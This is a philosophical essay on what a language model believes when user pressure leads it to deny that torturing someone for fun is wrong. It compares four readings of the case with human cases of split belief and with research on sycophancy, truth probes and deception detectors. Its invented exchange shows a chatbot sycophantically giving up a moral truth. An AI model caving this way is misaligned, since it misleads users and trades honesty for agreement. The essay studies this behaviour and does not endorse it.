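# Whether there is a fact of the matter about what a language model believes under pressure

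## Four readings of a model that gives way, and what it means for none to be the right one

People describe the output of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, in the words they use for one another, saying that a model thinks, believes or has changed its mind. These words become hard to apply when a model gives up something plainly true under pressure. Pressure is anything in a conversation that pushes a model off its answer without giving it good evidence, such as repeated disagreement, claimed authority or a misleading argument. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what the model believes once it has given way, and some doubt that there is a fact of the matter.

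In an invented exchange, a user asks a chatbot whether torturing someone for fun is wrong, and the chatbot answers that it is. The user objects that no instrument can detect wrongness. The chatbot grants this and keeps its answer. The user argues that moral words only express feelings and that feelings differ between societies, then adds that anyone who teaches ethics for a living, as the user claims to do, knows this. The chatbot hedges. On the fifth turn it writes that the user is right and that torturing someone for fun is not wrong.

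One could read that last sentence as concept loss, meaning that the model no longer means by "wrong" what competent speakers mean by it, and so has not denied what it affirmed at the start. Defenders of the moral fixed points thesis, which holds that a few plain moral claims are conceptual truths, have a special reason to take this reading seriously. One could also read it as error, meaning that the model has the concept and now believes something false. On the persona reading, the words express the view of a character the model plays, perhaps a hard-headed sceptic elicited by the user's arguments. On the compliance reading, the model still believes that torture for fun is wrong but says otherwise because the user pushes for it.

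These readings lead to different expectations about what the model will answer next, if the same conversation goes on:

| Reading | Questions about other cruel acts, and about what follows | A request to drop any role | The user changes sides without a new argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | "Wrong" goes astray in other sentences too; the model may call an act "not wrong" and add that nobody should ever do it | No change | No settled pattern |
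| Error | Normal use of "wrong" elsewhere; no grounds found for blaming this torturer | No change | No change until a good argument turns up |
| Persona | Whatever the character would answer, also about theft or promises | Back to "wrong" | No change, if the character is stubborn |
| Compliance | Ordinary judgments wherever the user has shown no preference | Back to "wrong" only if the user seems to want that | Back to "wrong" at once |

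The experiments are less clear-cut than the table. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, tried the request to drop the role on Google's Gemini. After prompts that cast it in an implausible part, Gemini almost always returned to its usual identity when asked. But when a prompt simply told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get it to drop that identity, and they took this to mean that the prompt had changed what Gemini believed about itself. So a model that stays in character after this request may be playing the part well, or it may believe that it is the character.

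*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) provides an example for the compliance row. A model agreed with opposing stances when the prompt had the tone of a casual friend, but agreement fell to 5% with neutral wording and 2% with expert wording. The model seems to be going along with whoever it is talking to. However, someone who favours the persona reading could reply that the friendly tone led the model to play an agreeable friend.

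### What a language model does with a conversation

A language model is an artificial neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) is. Software picks a probable token, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, warn against concluding from this that a model only predicts tokens, because a training objective doesn't fully describe what the trained system does.

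A model's context window is the text it can take in at one time. In an ordinary chat, this holds the conversation so far, including the user's arguments and the model's own earlier answers. The network's weights, the numbers adjusted in training, stay fixed while people chat with it. Many people would first test what the model believes by asking again in a new conversation. Unless the product carries notes from one chat to the next, the user's arguments will be gone, and the model will probably answer "wrong". This doesn't show that it believed this all along, because a false belief that depended on the earlier text would also disappear with that text.

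Developers make a chatbot in two stages. Pretraining on a large body of text produces a base model, which continues any text plausibly but is not much use for conversation. Developers then train it further on sample dialogues and human rankings of its answers, to favour replies that are helpful, honest and harmless. This produces an assistant character, which researchers can study as one character among others. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) started from a list of 275 roles, computed a direction in the model's internal activity for different characters, and looked at where the default assistant lies among them. If the persona reading treats the sceptic of the fifth turn as a character, it should also treat the assistant who said on the first turn that torture is wrong as one. Anyone who calls only the later answer a performance needs to explain why the assistant's view counts as the model's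 own.

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it recomputes a long list of numbers for every token, drawing on the tokens before it. Researchers can read all of these numbers, called activations, but must still work out what they represent. The usual tool for this is the linear probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a property from activations. To build a truth probe, researchers collect the activations a model produces for statements already labelled true or false, train the classifier on them and test it on new statements.

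Probes can detect detailed information in a model's activations. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes could then tell from the activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. A probe may find information that the model never uses, so researchers also alter the activations and check how the output changes. In the Othello model, flipping the internal state of a square changed the next move in the way the rules required. Truth is harder to detect than the colour of a square. Millière and Buckner report earlier work by Levinstein and Herrmann in which truth probes did worse than chance on the negations of the statements used to train them. Those probes had presumably learned to detect something that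 only correlates with truth, such as being a simple positive sentence like those in an encyclopedia.

The behaviour in the invented exchange is called sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) makes the definition more precise by comparing the model's answers with and without the user's opinion in the prompt. Agreement counts as sycophantic only if the stated opinion changed the answer. This definition does not specify why the answer changed, so it is compatible with all four readings.

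Some evidence suggests that models give way for more than one reason. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) points out that the share of answers a model changes depends on both how much the user's suggestion influences it and how firmly it held the answer to begin with. A model that gives way may therefore be easily swayed, or it may never have been sure. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examined attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. It found that a model can abandon a correct answer both when a user states a wrong opinion and when a user only asks "Are you sure?", but that distinct sets of heads are involved. The same reading might not fit both cases, even if the model's replies look alike.

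### Where three accounts of belief would look

Representationalists hold that to believe something is to have an internal representation of it that plays the right role. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), most contemporary philosophers of mind accept the bulk of this view. The representation must be ready for use in inference and in deciding what to do, not just stored. A representationalist would therefore check whether some pattern of activations inside the model marks the claim "torture for fun is wrong" as true on the first turn and false on the fifth. If the mark flips, and flipping it back restores the old answer, that favours the error reading. If the mark stays the same while the output changes, that favours the persona or compliance reading, without deciding between them. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe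 What They Say?*, found the second pattern in models prompted to play historical figures. The models' assertions changed, but the readings of truth probes changed little. Goldstein and Levinstein think the representationalist has an easier job with language models than with brains, because the inside of a model is fully open to inspection. But they also think a representation may not deserve to count as a belief if it does not guide behaviour steadily from one prompt to the next.

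For dispositionalists the internal wiring matters only for what it disposes the believer to do. To believe something is to be disposed to act, reason and, on some versions, feel in the ways typical of that belief. One sentence on the fifth turn is then a small part of the evidence. The dispositionalist would want to know whether the model now helps to plan a cruel prank, whether it still condemns a torturer in a story it is writing, and whether it infers that the victim has no complaint. Insincere speech is no mystery on this view, provided that the rest of the pattern is there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of a Muscovite in 1937 who believes that Stalin's purges are wrong and tells nobody. On a liberal version of the view, which allows for private reactions, the belief consists partly in what this person mutters inwardly and in the disapproval they feel. Whether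 a language model has anything of the kind is unclear, and on the version that Eric Schwitzgebel defends this has a cost. As Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, explain, an artificial system with the right behaviour and inferences but no conscious experience would be at most a borderline believer on his view. (Human beings, too, can be in between believing and not believing.)

Interpretationists, chiefly Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, say that a system has the beliefs and desires that best make sense of its behaviour as roughly rational. They would look for the beliefs and desires that best explain the whole conversation and whatever else the model does. But different combinations can explain the same behaviour. A model that believes torture for fun is not wrong and wants to tell the truth will write the sentence in the fifth turn, and so will a model that believes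 torture is wrong and wants to please the user. With an animal, an observer can assume hunger or fear and work back to what it believes. A language model's desires, as Smith and colleagues note, are as uncertain as its beliefs, and in a plain chat there is no other behaviour to check its words against. More behaviour may show which combination fits better, for instance if the user changes sides. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dennett and Davidson both accept that incompatible interpretations may sometimes be equally good, and that there may then be no fact about which is correct.

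### Five claims that are easy to confuse

People who say that nobody can tell what a model believes may have any of these in mind:

1. One of the readings is true, and we do not know which.
2. No reading is determinately true.
3. The true reading varies with the context.
4. Several readings are each partly true.
5. The model has no beliefs at all.

Ignorance and indeterminacy are the two most often confused. If someone tosses a coin in the dark and it rolls into a drain before anybody looks, it still landed heads or tails, and with more information we could find out which. Whether a man with thin hair on top and a fair amount at the sides is bald may have no answer, even if we count every hair, because neither his scalp nor the way people use the word settles it. Some philosophers think that a hidden cut-off exists even here, at some exact number of hairs, which would make his baldness a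 case of ignorance, like the coin.

Smith and colleagues write that claims about a model's beliefs and goals are "in the best case difficult and in the worst case possibly underdetermined". The difficult case is like the coin. "Underdetermined" could mean that the evidence doesn't settle what the model believes, or that the facts don't. Elsewhere they lean towards the second meaning. In their example, someone says that they left their keycard at home. Many propositions could describe this person's belief, such as that the card is on the bed, in a coat pocket or on some flat surface, and Smith and colleagues doubt that there is a deeper truth about which one does. But the person definitely believes that the card is not at the office. A little indeterminacy about the details of a belief is common and harmless. To say that there is no fact about what the model believes in the torture exchange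 would be a much stronger claim, because the readings disagree about whether it believes a plain sentence or its denial.

What one should conclude when no single reading wins depends heavily on which account of belief one accepts. Suppose the error and compliance readings both fit everything the model writes, and would still fit whatever anyone asked it. For an interpretationist, it is then indeterminate what the model believes, because nothing beyond the pattern of behaviour could decide between the readings. A representationalist can say that the readings are tied only on behaviour, and that the model's activations may still show which one is true. Failure to find the answer in transcripts is therefore weak evidence that there is none, unless one already accepts that transcripts, actual and possible, are the only evidence.

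A belief is context-relative if a subject has it relative to one situation, purpose or interpreter and lacks it relative to another. Within each situation, whether the subject has the belief can still be definite. Goldstein and Levinstein consider a version of this on which each session with a model produces a new agent with its own beliefs and desires. If so, opposite answers in two sessions need not be a contradiction, any more than a disagreement between two people is. It is less clear how this helps with the invented exchange, where the change happens inside one session. We would have to distinguish what the model believes at turn one from what it believes at turn five, and that begins to look like an ordinary change of mind.

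Pluralism about belief is the view that "belief" covers several states, which can occur separately. A model's activations may still mark torture as wrong while the model reasons and advises, for the rest of the conversation, as though it were not. The compliance reading would then be right about the stored representation, and the error reading would be right about the working premise. Philosophers already draw a similar distinction for people, between believing a claim and accepting it, which means treating it as settled for some practical purpose. A scientist, for example, may build on a theory without thinking it literally true. On the pluralist view, both the stored representation and the working premise are determinate, and the mistake is to ask which of them is the belief.

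Finally, someone may deny that language models have beliefs, either because nobody does (eliminativists think "belief" belongs to a false theory of the mind) or because models in particular lack something that belief requires. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that ascribing beliefs to highly capable models predicts their behaviour well, but concedes that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that these are beliefs. On a deflationary view, having a belief requires little or nothing beyond its being apt or useful to ascribe it, so these results would come close to showing that models have beliefs. If the sceptic is right, the error and compliance readings are both plainly false, since each credits the model with a belief. The persona reading might still be right, because a character in a story can hold opinions even if whatever produces the story holds none.

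Anyone who reports that a model "really thinks" torture is wrong and merely caved in has picked one reading and rejected the other three. If one of the four is right and we don't know which, further tests could confirm that report. If none is right, no test can confirm it, and we can accurately report only what the model answers and does under which conditions.

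## People who say one thing and live by another

Philosophers puzzled over what people "really think" long before chatbots existed, because people often profess one thing and live by another. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Eric Schwitzgebel describes Juliet, a white philosophy professor who has studied the research on race and intelligence and concluded that all races are equally intelligent. She argues for this sincerely and well. But on the first day of term, the black students in her class never look bright to her. She is more surprised by a good comment from a black student than from a white one, and she needs more evidence to be convinced that a black job applicant is capable. She may know all this about herself and be trying to change.

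Schwitzgebel draws four rival answers to whether Juliet believes that the races are equally intelligent from other philosophers, none of whom wrote about exactly this case. Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler would say that she does, because they take belief to be the part of our mental life that responds to evidence and argument. They would attribute her reactions in class to something else, which Gendler calls "alief", an automatic response that can conflict with what a person believes. David Hunter's view implies that Juliet believes the opposite of what she professes. Darrell Rowbottom's implies that she switches between the two beliefs, and Brie Gertler's that she holds both at once.

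Schwitzgebel rejects all four. He thinks it is not quite right to say either that Juliet has the belief or that she lacks it, and he calls such cases "in-between". He compares her to a computer that hardly ever crashes except after a print job. It is fine to call the computer stable if his son wants to play games on a plane, and fine to say it isn't if a friend wants to print her dissertation. Someone describing the computer carefully, for no particular purpose, will give neither answer and will explain when it crashes. Likewise, we can say that Juliet has the belief if we only want to know which side she will take in a debate, and one black student can fairly warn another who is thinking of taking her class that she doesn't.

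Schwitzgebel argues that such cases must exist because many dispositions go with a belief. Someone who believes that the ice is thin will tend to say so, skate warily, warn others and shudder at the thought of falling in. If he fails to warn the others because he would enjoy seeing them fall, this doesn't count against his believing it. But not every failure can have an excuse of this kind, or we could credit anyone with any belief. So some people must have part of the pattern and lack the rest without an excuse. They may have nearly all of it or hardly any, and no sharp line divides the believers from the others. Schwitzgebel thinks that representationalists and interpretationists must accept this too, because an internal representation can function as a belief in only some of a person's thinking, and an interpretation can fit only some of a person's behaviour.

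An earlier draft of Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* included a character, Na, whose case is closer to the invented exchange about torture. Reading A. J. Ayer and R. M. Hare has persuaded her that moral claims cannot literally be true or false, a theory similar to the one the user pressed on the chatbot. She thinks the opposing view is nonsense, but later finds herself assuming it. If Na announced, fresh from her reading, that it isn't true that torture is wrong, her friends would hardly conclude that she had lost the concept or become indifferent to torture. They would wait to see how she went on judging people.

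### The pattern that makes a belief

Schwitzgebel's *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002) gives the theory behind these verdicts. He uses "stereotype" to mean the cluster of properties that people tend to associate with something, as they associate stripes and four legs with tigers. In a dispositional stereotype, the properties are dispositions. The stereotype for believing that there is beer in the fridge includes saying so when asked, going to the fridge when one wants a beer, feeling surprise at finding none, and concluding that there is beer in the house. Having the belief means matching the stereotype closely enough and in the right respects, and how close the match must be depends on the context in which someone ascribes the belief. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient. A person can even assent inwardly to a sentence without quite believing it, for instance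 because of self-deception.

Schwitzgebel counts yielding to outside pressure among the excuses. If a gunman forces Joe to deny that there is beer in his fridge, Joe still believes that there is, and he will talk and act accordingly once the gunman leaves. The compliance reading treats the user's insistence like the gunman's threat. But Schwitzgebel doubts that any rule can separate excused failures from real ones, so he looks at how far a failure spreads and how much it matters. If the chatbot says that torture for fun is not wrong but condemns it in every other answer, the excuse is good. The more it also advises people as though torture were harmless, the less of the old belief remains.

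In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel defends superficialism, the view that what someone believes depends entirely on how they would act, what they would consciously experience and how they would reason. Underlying brain states or mechanisms matter only because they support this pattern. Most people already think of personality traits this way, since anyone thoroughly disposed to act and feel like an extravert is an extravert, whatever their brain is like.

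He supports superficialism with the example of an alien whose insides are as different from ours as possible. The alien sees an advertisement for plaid dungarees, recoils, would never buy a pair except as a joke, and thinks less of anyone who does. Most of us, he suggests, would say that the alien believes plaid dungarees are hideous. He also argues on practical grounds that if we kept the word "belief" for creatures built like us and said that the others had "schmeliefs", we would soon want a third word for what both groups have in common. We would use that word most, since we rarely know what goes on inside the people we meet.

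A superficialist can use a probe of a model's activations as evidence of what the model would do in other situations. But if the probe marked "torture for fun is wrong" as true, but nothing the model did or would do fit that claim, the superficialist would not say that the model believed it.

### Beliefs that don't show

Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, object that most beliefs have no stereotype to match. What people do because of a belief depends on what else they believe and want. Socrates believed that his cup held hemlock, and he drank it. Someone who believes that it is 6.30 in the morning may leap out of bed or go back to sleep, and no one could list everything that people with this belief might do in different situations. Most of us who believe that Napoleon died on St Helena do almost nothing because of it except say so when asked, and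 then only if we want to be informative. The belief that there is beer in the fridge seems to have a stereotype because most people who discuss the example share the same tastes and manners.

Schwitzgebel can reply that Socrates had an excuse, and that inferences and inner reactions also belong to the stereotype. He could add that a moral belief has a richer stereotype than a belief about Napoleon, since it normally comes with blame, guilt and indignation. But a chat with a language model is close to the thin case. Most of what we can observe is that the model says torture is wrong when asked, provided it aims to be informative. The error and compliance readings disagree precisely about whether it aims to inform the user or please him.

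Moore and Botterill explain people like Juliet using a distinction, borrowed from Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum, between failing to store a belief and failing to access it. Someone who can't recall an old friend's name may still pick it out from a list, so the name was in memory. Schwitzgebel's forgetful driver, Ben, reads an email saying that the bridge on his way to work is closed, but drives towards it the next morning. Moore and Botterill suggest that in his drowsy state Ben fails to access the new belief and falls back on habit, or on an old belief that still controls his driving. In the version of Juliet's case that they discuss, she professes that all races are equally beautiful but responds more favourably to images of conventional white beauty. Similarly, they think she has the belief she professes, alongside other information that unconsciously affects her reactions.

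These explanations have an advantage over calling every case "in-between", because they predict what would help. A reminder at the right moment would help Ben, but reminding Juliet of what she professes may change little, since she hasn't forgotten it. But explaining a case by failed access requires independent evidence that the person had the belief. The list provides this evidence in the case of the friend's name. Without it, one could credit a person with any belief and say they failed to access it. Anyone who says that a chatbot still has its old belief about torture somewhere in its weights needs such evidence too.

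Moore and Botterill are content to leave it vague what a person believes when a representation affects only one subsystem of the mind, or only in rare circumstances. They disagree with Schwitzgebel mainly about whether there is more to discover once we know all of a person's dispositions.

### One mind with several bodies of belief

Another of Schwitzgebel's characters, Antonio, feels sure in church that there is a higher power but doesn't defend religion in debates. Moore and Botterill say he has conflicting beliefs and that circumstances determine which one influences what he does. Other philosophers have developed this idea into a general account called fragmentation, in which a person has several separate sets of beliefs that guide them in different situations.

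David Lewis wrote in 1982 that he had believed Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and the two were roughly parallel. He didn't notice that these beliefs couldn't all be true because he relied on different ones at different times. Andy Egan argued in 2008 that such divisions can be useful. If people automatically believe much of what they seem to see, it helps that a mistake can stay in one compartment instead of spreading to everything else they think. Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo describe a person's state of mind with a table that lists the information available for each task. For example, many people can't think of an English word that ends in "mt" but can confirm at once that "dreamt" does. Each entry can be definite, and Elga and Rayo see no need to add a single answer about what the person believes overall.

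If Juliet's beliefs are fragmented, she can believe in equality when she debates and something else when she marks essays. What she believes then depends on the situation, but there is still a fact about what she believes in each one. Language models may be divided in a similar way. The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"* reports an experiment in which Anthropic found that its model Claude uses one mechanism for the fact that bananas are yellow and an unconnected one to confirm that the sentence "Bananas are yellow" is true. Josh Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, compares people who expect a model to be coherent with someone who finds pizza recommended on one page of a book and pasta on another, and asks which the book really prefers. His comparison goes further than the experiment, because a book has no opinions, whereas the two mechanisms could equally well belong to a system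 that has beliefs, as a fragmented person does in every fragment. It is unclear how much fragmentation explains in the torture exchange. The user asks the same question throughout, so one would have to say that his arguments moved the model from one fragment to another.

### Failing to believe without believing something else

Tumulty (2014), in *Managing Mismatch Between Belief and Behavior*, sides with Schwitzgebel against what she calls the Determinacy View. This covers any account on which Juliet definitely has particular beliefs and her odd behaviour comes from a conflict between states she is fully in.

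Tumulty first sets aside cases where we merely lack information. Frances has a close friend, Harry, who cares a great deal about having his birthday remembered. She can tell anyone who asks that it is on 13 April, yet she does nothing on the day. If we learn that Harry had offended her a few days earlier and she had decided he deserved no greeting, the puzzle disappears, because she knew the date all along. Tumulty is interested in cases that remain puzzling even when we know all such facts. In those cases, she thinks, a general statement that Juliet believes in equality, or that she believes the opposite, is neither true nor false. An older student may still tell a younger one that Juliet is a racist, because both know that the question is what her classes will be like.

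Tumulty's main argument is that defenders of the Determinacy View assume too much about failure. They reason that if Juliet doesn't manage to think and act as an egalitarian, she must be fully in some other state, such as a racist belief, a fear or an alief. But failing at one thing doesn't require succeeding at another. A pianist who breaks down halfway through a sonata hasn't performed a different piece. Juliet may be trying to be an egalitarian and falling short, and Tumulty thinks we don't need to find another state that she is fully in. She adds that describing people's beliefs can help to shape them. Juliet may come closer to believing in equality because she and others describe her that way, and it is easier to see how this could happen if what she believes is not already settled.

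Tumulty's argument about failure matters for the chatbot because, on both the error and compliance readings, the chatbot has a definite belief when it gives its last answer. If she is right, the user's pressure may instead have broken up the old belief without producing a new one, which would be indeterminacy in the strict sense. Before concluding this about a model, though, one should look for an ordinary fact that removes the puzzle, as Tumulty does with Frances. For example, if the model goes back to its first answer as soon as the user seems to want it, compliance explains the case well enough.

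### The priest and the deacon

Curry (2020), in *Interpretivism and norms*, describes a Catholic parishioner who asks sceptical questions at Bible study and says that she is "not so sure about the whole Easter thing", but who also goes to mass every Sunday and professes her faith with everyone else. The deacon takes her at her word and concludes that she disbelieves in the resurrection. The priest thinks thoughtful participation in the life of the church is the surest sign of belief, so he concludes that she believes in it. The two men agree about everything she does, thinks and feels, but disagree about which pattern of these amounts to believing in the resurrection.

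Davidson would say at least one of the men is mistaken, and Dennett would ask whose interpretation predicts her behaviour better. Curry thinks both men are right. Each has a model, or rough picture, of what a believer in the resurrection is like, and the parishioner fits only the priest's. Curry compares this to colour. If a bear sees a raspberry as a more vibrant red than we do, the berry is vibrant relative to the bear and dull relative to us, and neither perception is wrong.

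Curry calls this "intersubjective indeterminacy", meaning that no single answer holds for every interpreter. In *Why dispositionalism needs interpretivism*, Curry (2023) denies having claimed that the parishioner's beliefs are objectively indeterminate. She objectively believes one thing relative to the priest and another relative to the deacon. The priest can also recognize that the deacon is right by the deacon's standard without adopting that standard. Curry also draws a comparison with food. A peach is nutritious only in relation to creatures that can digest it, but whether it nourishes a given animal is not subjective. Juliet's case, as Tumulty describes it, is different because a general claim about what she believes lacks a truth value even when we specify whose claim it is.

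Curry argues that dispositionalists already need an interpreter. If believing something means having the appropriate dispositions, they must explain what makes certain dispositions appropriate and groups them together as one belief. They could point to an inner state that produces all of them, but then they would have given up superficialism. Otherwise, he argues, the dispositions belong together because they fit a stereotype in the minds of people who ascribe beliefs. Schwitzgebel admits that people's stereotypes differ somewhat, though he usually writes as if each belief had only one.

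This position has odd consequences, which Curry accepts. If the deacon comes round to the priest's way of thinking, he will be right to say that the parishioner believes in the resurrection, even though he was also right to deny it before and nothing about her has changed. A model of belief can also predict people's behaviour poorly and still yield true attributions. It seems to follow that somebody who counts one clear statement as belief will be right that the chatbot believes torture for fun is not wrong, while somebody who looks at the whole conversation may be right to deny it. Attributions are then too easily true to settle anything that matters to us, and we have to ask which standard suits our purpose. The priest and the deacon could do much of their work without a standard. As Curry notes, if they described this one woman in detail, they might well agree that she has a sceptical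 but reverent attitude to the resurrection.

A pluralist about belief could explain the disagreement without making belief relative to interpreters. *Evidence for Multiple Kinds of Belief in Theory of Mind* (Vesga, Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo, 2025) reports three studies with 1,843 adults in the United States, which found that people attribute different kinds of belief depending on whether a belief mainly serves to track the truth or plays some other role. Perhaps the deacon is talking about the parishioner's opinion of what happened on the third day, and the priest about the faith she shares with her parish. She could have one and lack the other. However, the studies concern how people think about beliefs, so they don't establish that believers themselves have two kinds of state.

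### Whether beliefs are real

Curry's second paper is a reply to Krzysztof Posłajko, who thinks dispositionalists do better without interpreters. Posłajko's own view, in *Unreal Beliefs* (2024), is a mild antirealism. According to Schwitzgebel, Posłajko thinks ordinary people take beliefs to be states stored inside us that cause what we do. If there are no such states, or if they don't form a natural kind, our concept of belief is misleading and we should revise it. Posłajko thinks attributions of belief can still be true and useful, and that people are wrong only about what sort of thing a belief is.

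Schwitzgebel replies that the ordinary concept of belief requires less than this. People sometimes talk as if beliefs were items in storage, but they would also readily ascribe beliefs to an alien with nothing similar inside. Saying that someone acted "because" of a belief doesn't prove much either. We also say that a glass breaks because it is fragile, and fragility is a disposition. We say that the slope of a curve increases because its equation is exponential, and that isn't a causal explanation. If the ordinary concept contains both ideas, we can make it precise in either way, and Schwitzgebel thinks the superficial way is more useful. He also considers categories such as fish real enough, even though biologists don't regard fish as a natural kind.

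Posłajko's antirealism leaves open whether it is determinate what a model believes. It rules out settling the question by finding a stored state that is the belief. But he allows that ordinary belief attributions can be true, and an attribution to a model might be true in the same sense if it were clearly correct under our practice of ascribing beliefs. That practice is still changing for machines. Posłajko mentions artificial systems only in passing, and Schwitzgebel has invited him to say what he thinks about them.

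### Applying the human cases to models

Schwitzgebel introduces the term "belief\*" to describe machines that may not be conscious. It means a state that is like belief but requires no conscious experience. A language model has a belief\* that Paris is the capital of France if it consistently says so when asked, often relies on this where it is relevant, rarely denies it or claims not to know, and draws the obvious conclusions from it. These dispositions must also be fairly stable unless someone presents new evidence.

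In March 2025 he thought that models failed these conditions on many subjects. They changed their answers, and users could easily get them to say something and then take it back. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes preferred waffles to eggs and sometimes eggs to waffles. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the element two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it answered iron, then counted along the row and ended up with cobalt, which is correct. Developers have released much stronger models since then, and even at the time he found the models very stable on common knowledge such as the capital of France. He doesn't expect a sharp line between a model's beliefs\* and its unstable answers, and suggests that an ascription of belief\* need only be good enough for the purpose at hand.

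The chatbot in the torture exchange changed its answer after some weak arguments and an appeal to authority, so by the stability requirement its belief\* that torture for fun is wrong was shaky at best. But it would be rash to credit it with a new belief\* that torture is not wrong. If the next user could change the answer back just as easily, that belief\* would fail the stability requirement too. In that case, neither the error reading nor the compliance reading describes the chatbot well, and it would be better to report how much persuasion it takes to change its answer in either direction.

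*Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) proposes a similar solution for belief in general. It argues that language models may be "minimal cognitive agents", with states that resemble beliefs and desires and perhaps little else. It contrasts this with the view that they only play roles. When an actor plays an angry man, the actor's own intentions explain why the character shouts. Someone who says that a model is only playing a role still has to explain what is playing it, particularly when the model takes in new information and pursues a goal over many steps. The persona reading of the torture exchange needs the same explanation. A possible answer is that training on human writing is enough to produce a convincing character, but the paper finds this less persuasive for today's assistants, which have steady personalities, than for the erratic base models of a few years ago.

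The paper suggests rating a state along several dimensions instead of treating belief as all or nothing. These dimensions include how well the state responds to evidence, how freely it combines with other beliefs in reasoning, and how much feeling comes with it. Human beliefs vary in these respects too. People with Capgras delusion insist that an impostor has replaced a close relative, often without working out who did this or why. Egan has suggested that such delusions are halfway between beliefs and imaginings.

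Graded belief is different from indeterminacy, though the two are easy to confuse. A man's height can be definite to the millimetre even when it is unclear whether he is tall. Similarly, a state could have a definite place on every dimension even if there were no answer to whether it is a belief. Rating states on these dimensions might show that the one behind the chatbot's first answer was more like a belief than the one behind its last. The paper also holds that we should attribute mental states to models on the basis of patterns that persist across contexts, and a single sentence on the fifth turn is weak evidence of such a pattern.

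Much of the evidence in the human cases is missing from a chat with a model. Juliet's surprise counts against her professed belief because she feels it. Schwitzgebel also describes Kaipeng, a convert to Stoicism who sincerely judges that death is not bad but still trembles on the battlefield. A model can write that it is uneasy about what it has just said, but it learned to write from people who describe their feelings, so we would expect such sentences whether or not it felt anything. Schwitzgebel requires conscious experience for full belief, so a model that feels nothing is at most an in-between believer, even about the capital of France and before any user puts pressure on it.

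The people in these examples also go on living after they state their views. Juliet marks essays term after term, the parishioner comes back every Sunday, and Na has time to notice that she doesn't live by her theory. A chatbot usually loses any opinion a user has talked it into when the conversation ends, so nobody can check whether it later acts on its new opinion of torture.

We know roughly what these people want. We excuse Joe's denial because we assume he wants to live, and we can guess that the parishioner wants to keep her place in the parish. It is much harder to tell what a chatbot has at stake when it gives way, or whether it has lasting interests at all. We may have more evidence about systems that act in the world. Schwitzgebel imagines a nursing robot that brings patients their pills. Someone secretly moves the pills, and the robot goes to the old drawer, looks for them there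 and asks whether anybody has taken them. We can tell where the robot believed\* the pills were because we know what it is trying to do, whereas a user who asks a chatbot about torture doesn't give it a comparable task.

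## A model argued into denying that cruelty is wrong

The puzzles about Juliet, the parishioner and Na arise even though we understand their words. We know what Juliet means by "intelligent", for example. But when the chatbot in the invented exchange writes that torturing someone for fun is not wrong, we can't assume we understand what it means. On the error reading the sentence is false, but on the concept loss reading it could be harmless or even true.

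### Moral claims that nobody can competently deny

In 2014 the philosophers Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau argued that some moral claims, which they call the moral fixed points, are like the claim that no married man is a bachelor. If a man kept insisting that his married brother was a bachelor, even after seeing the wedding photographs, we would begin to suspect that he didn't know what "bachelor" means. The fixed points include the claims that it is wrong to slaughter a fellow person for recreation, that it is wrong to humiliate others simply for pleasure, and that there is some moral reason to help people in distress if helping is very easy and requires very little sacrifice. By "wrong" they mean that there is a moral reason against the act, which weightier considerations could override. They restrict the claims to beings like us in a world like ours, so creatures who feel no pain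 are not a counterexample.

On their account, a concept is an abstract way of thinking about things that many people can share, not something in anyone's head. Each concept has an essence that makes it the concept it is. A claim of the form "x is F" is a conceptual truth if it is part of the essence of the concept F that anything falling under x must also fall under F. So "Recreational slaughter is wrong" is a conceptual truth if covering recreational slaughter is part of what makes the concept of wrongness the concept it is.

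"The Moral Fixed Points" gives four signs that the fixed points are conceptual truths. If they are true, they are necessarily true. They help define morality, so a set of rules that left out enough of them would not be a moral code. Denying them bewilders people who understand them. And if we can know them, we can know them just by understanding them.

Even if Cuneo and Shafer-Landau are right, a chatbot that denies a fixed point may still have the concept. They say that anyone who sincerely denies the fixed points has a "conceptual deficiency". This could mean that the person lacks the concept, grasps it too poorly to see that it covers the central cases, or has a confused version of it that doesn't apply to, say, conquered enemies. But it could also mean that the person has the concept and fails to acknowledge what it plainly implies, perhaps because of a philosophical argument. One of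 their examples is J. L. Mackie's argument that moral facts would be too strange to belong in the universe that science describes. The chatbot's user began with a crude version of this argument when he said that no instrument can detect wrongness.

Someone persuaded by Mackie's argument may still hate cruelty and find that it seems wrong. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau compare this with doubts about arithmetic. When we think about 2 + 3 = 5, it is hard to see how there could be no numbers, but we begin to wonder when we read a clever philosopher who says there are none. If the chatbot's denial is like this, the chatbot has the concept and has made a mistake with it.

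### Whether anything is wrong at all

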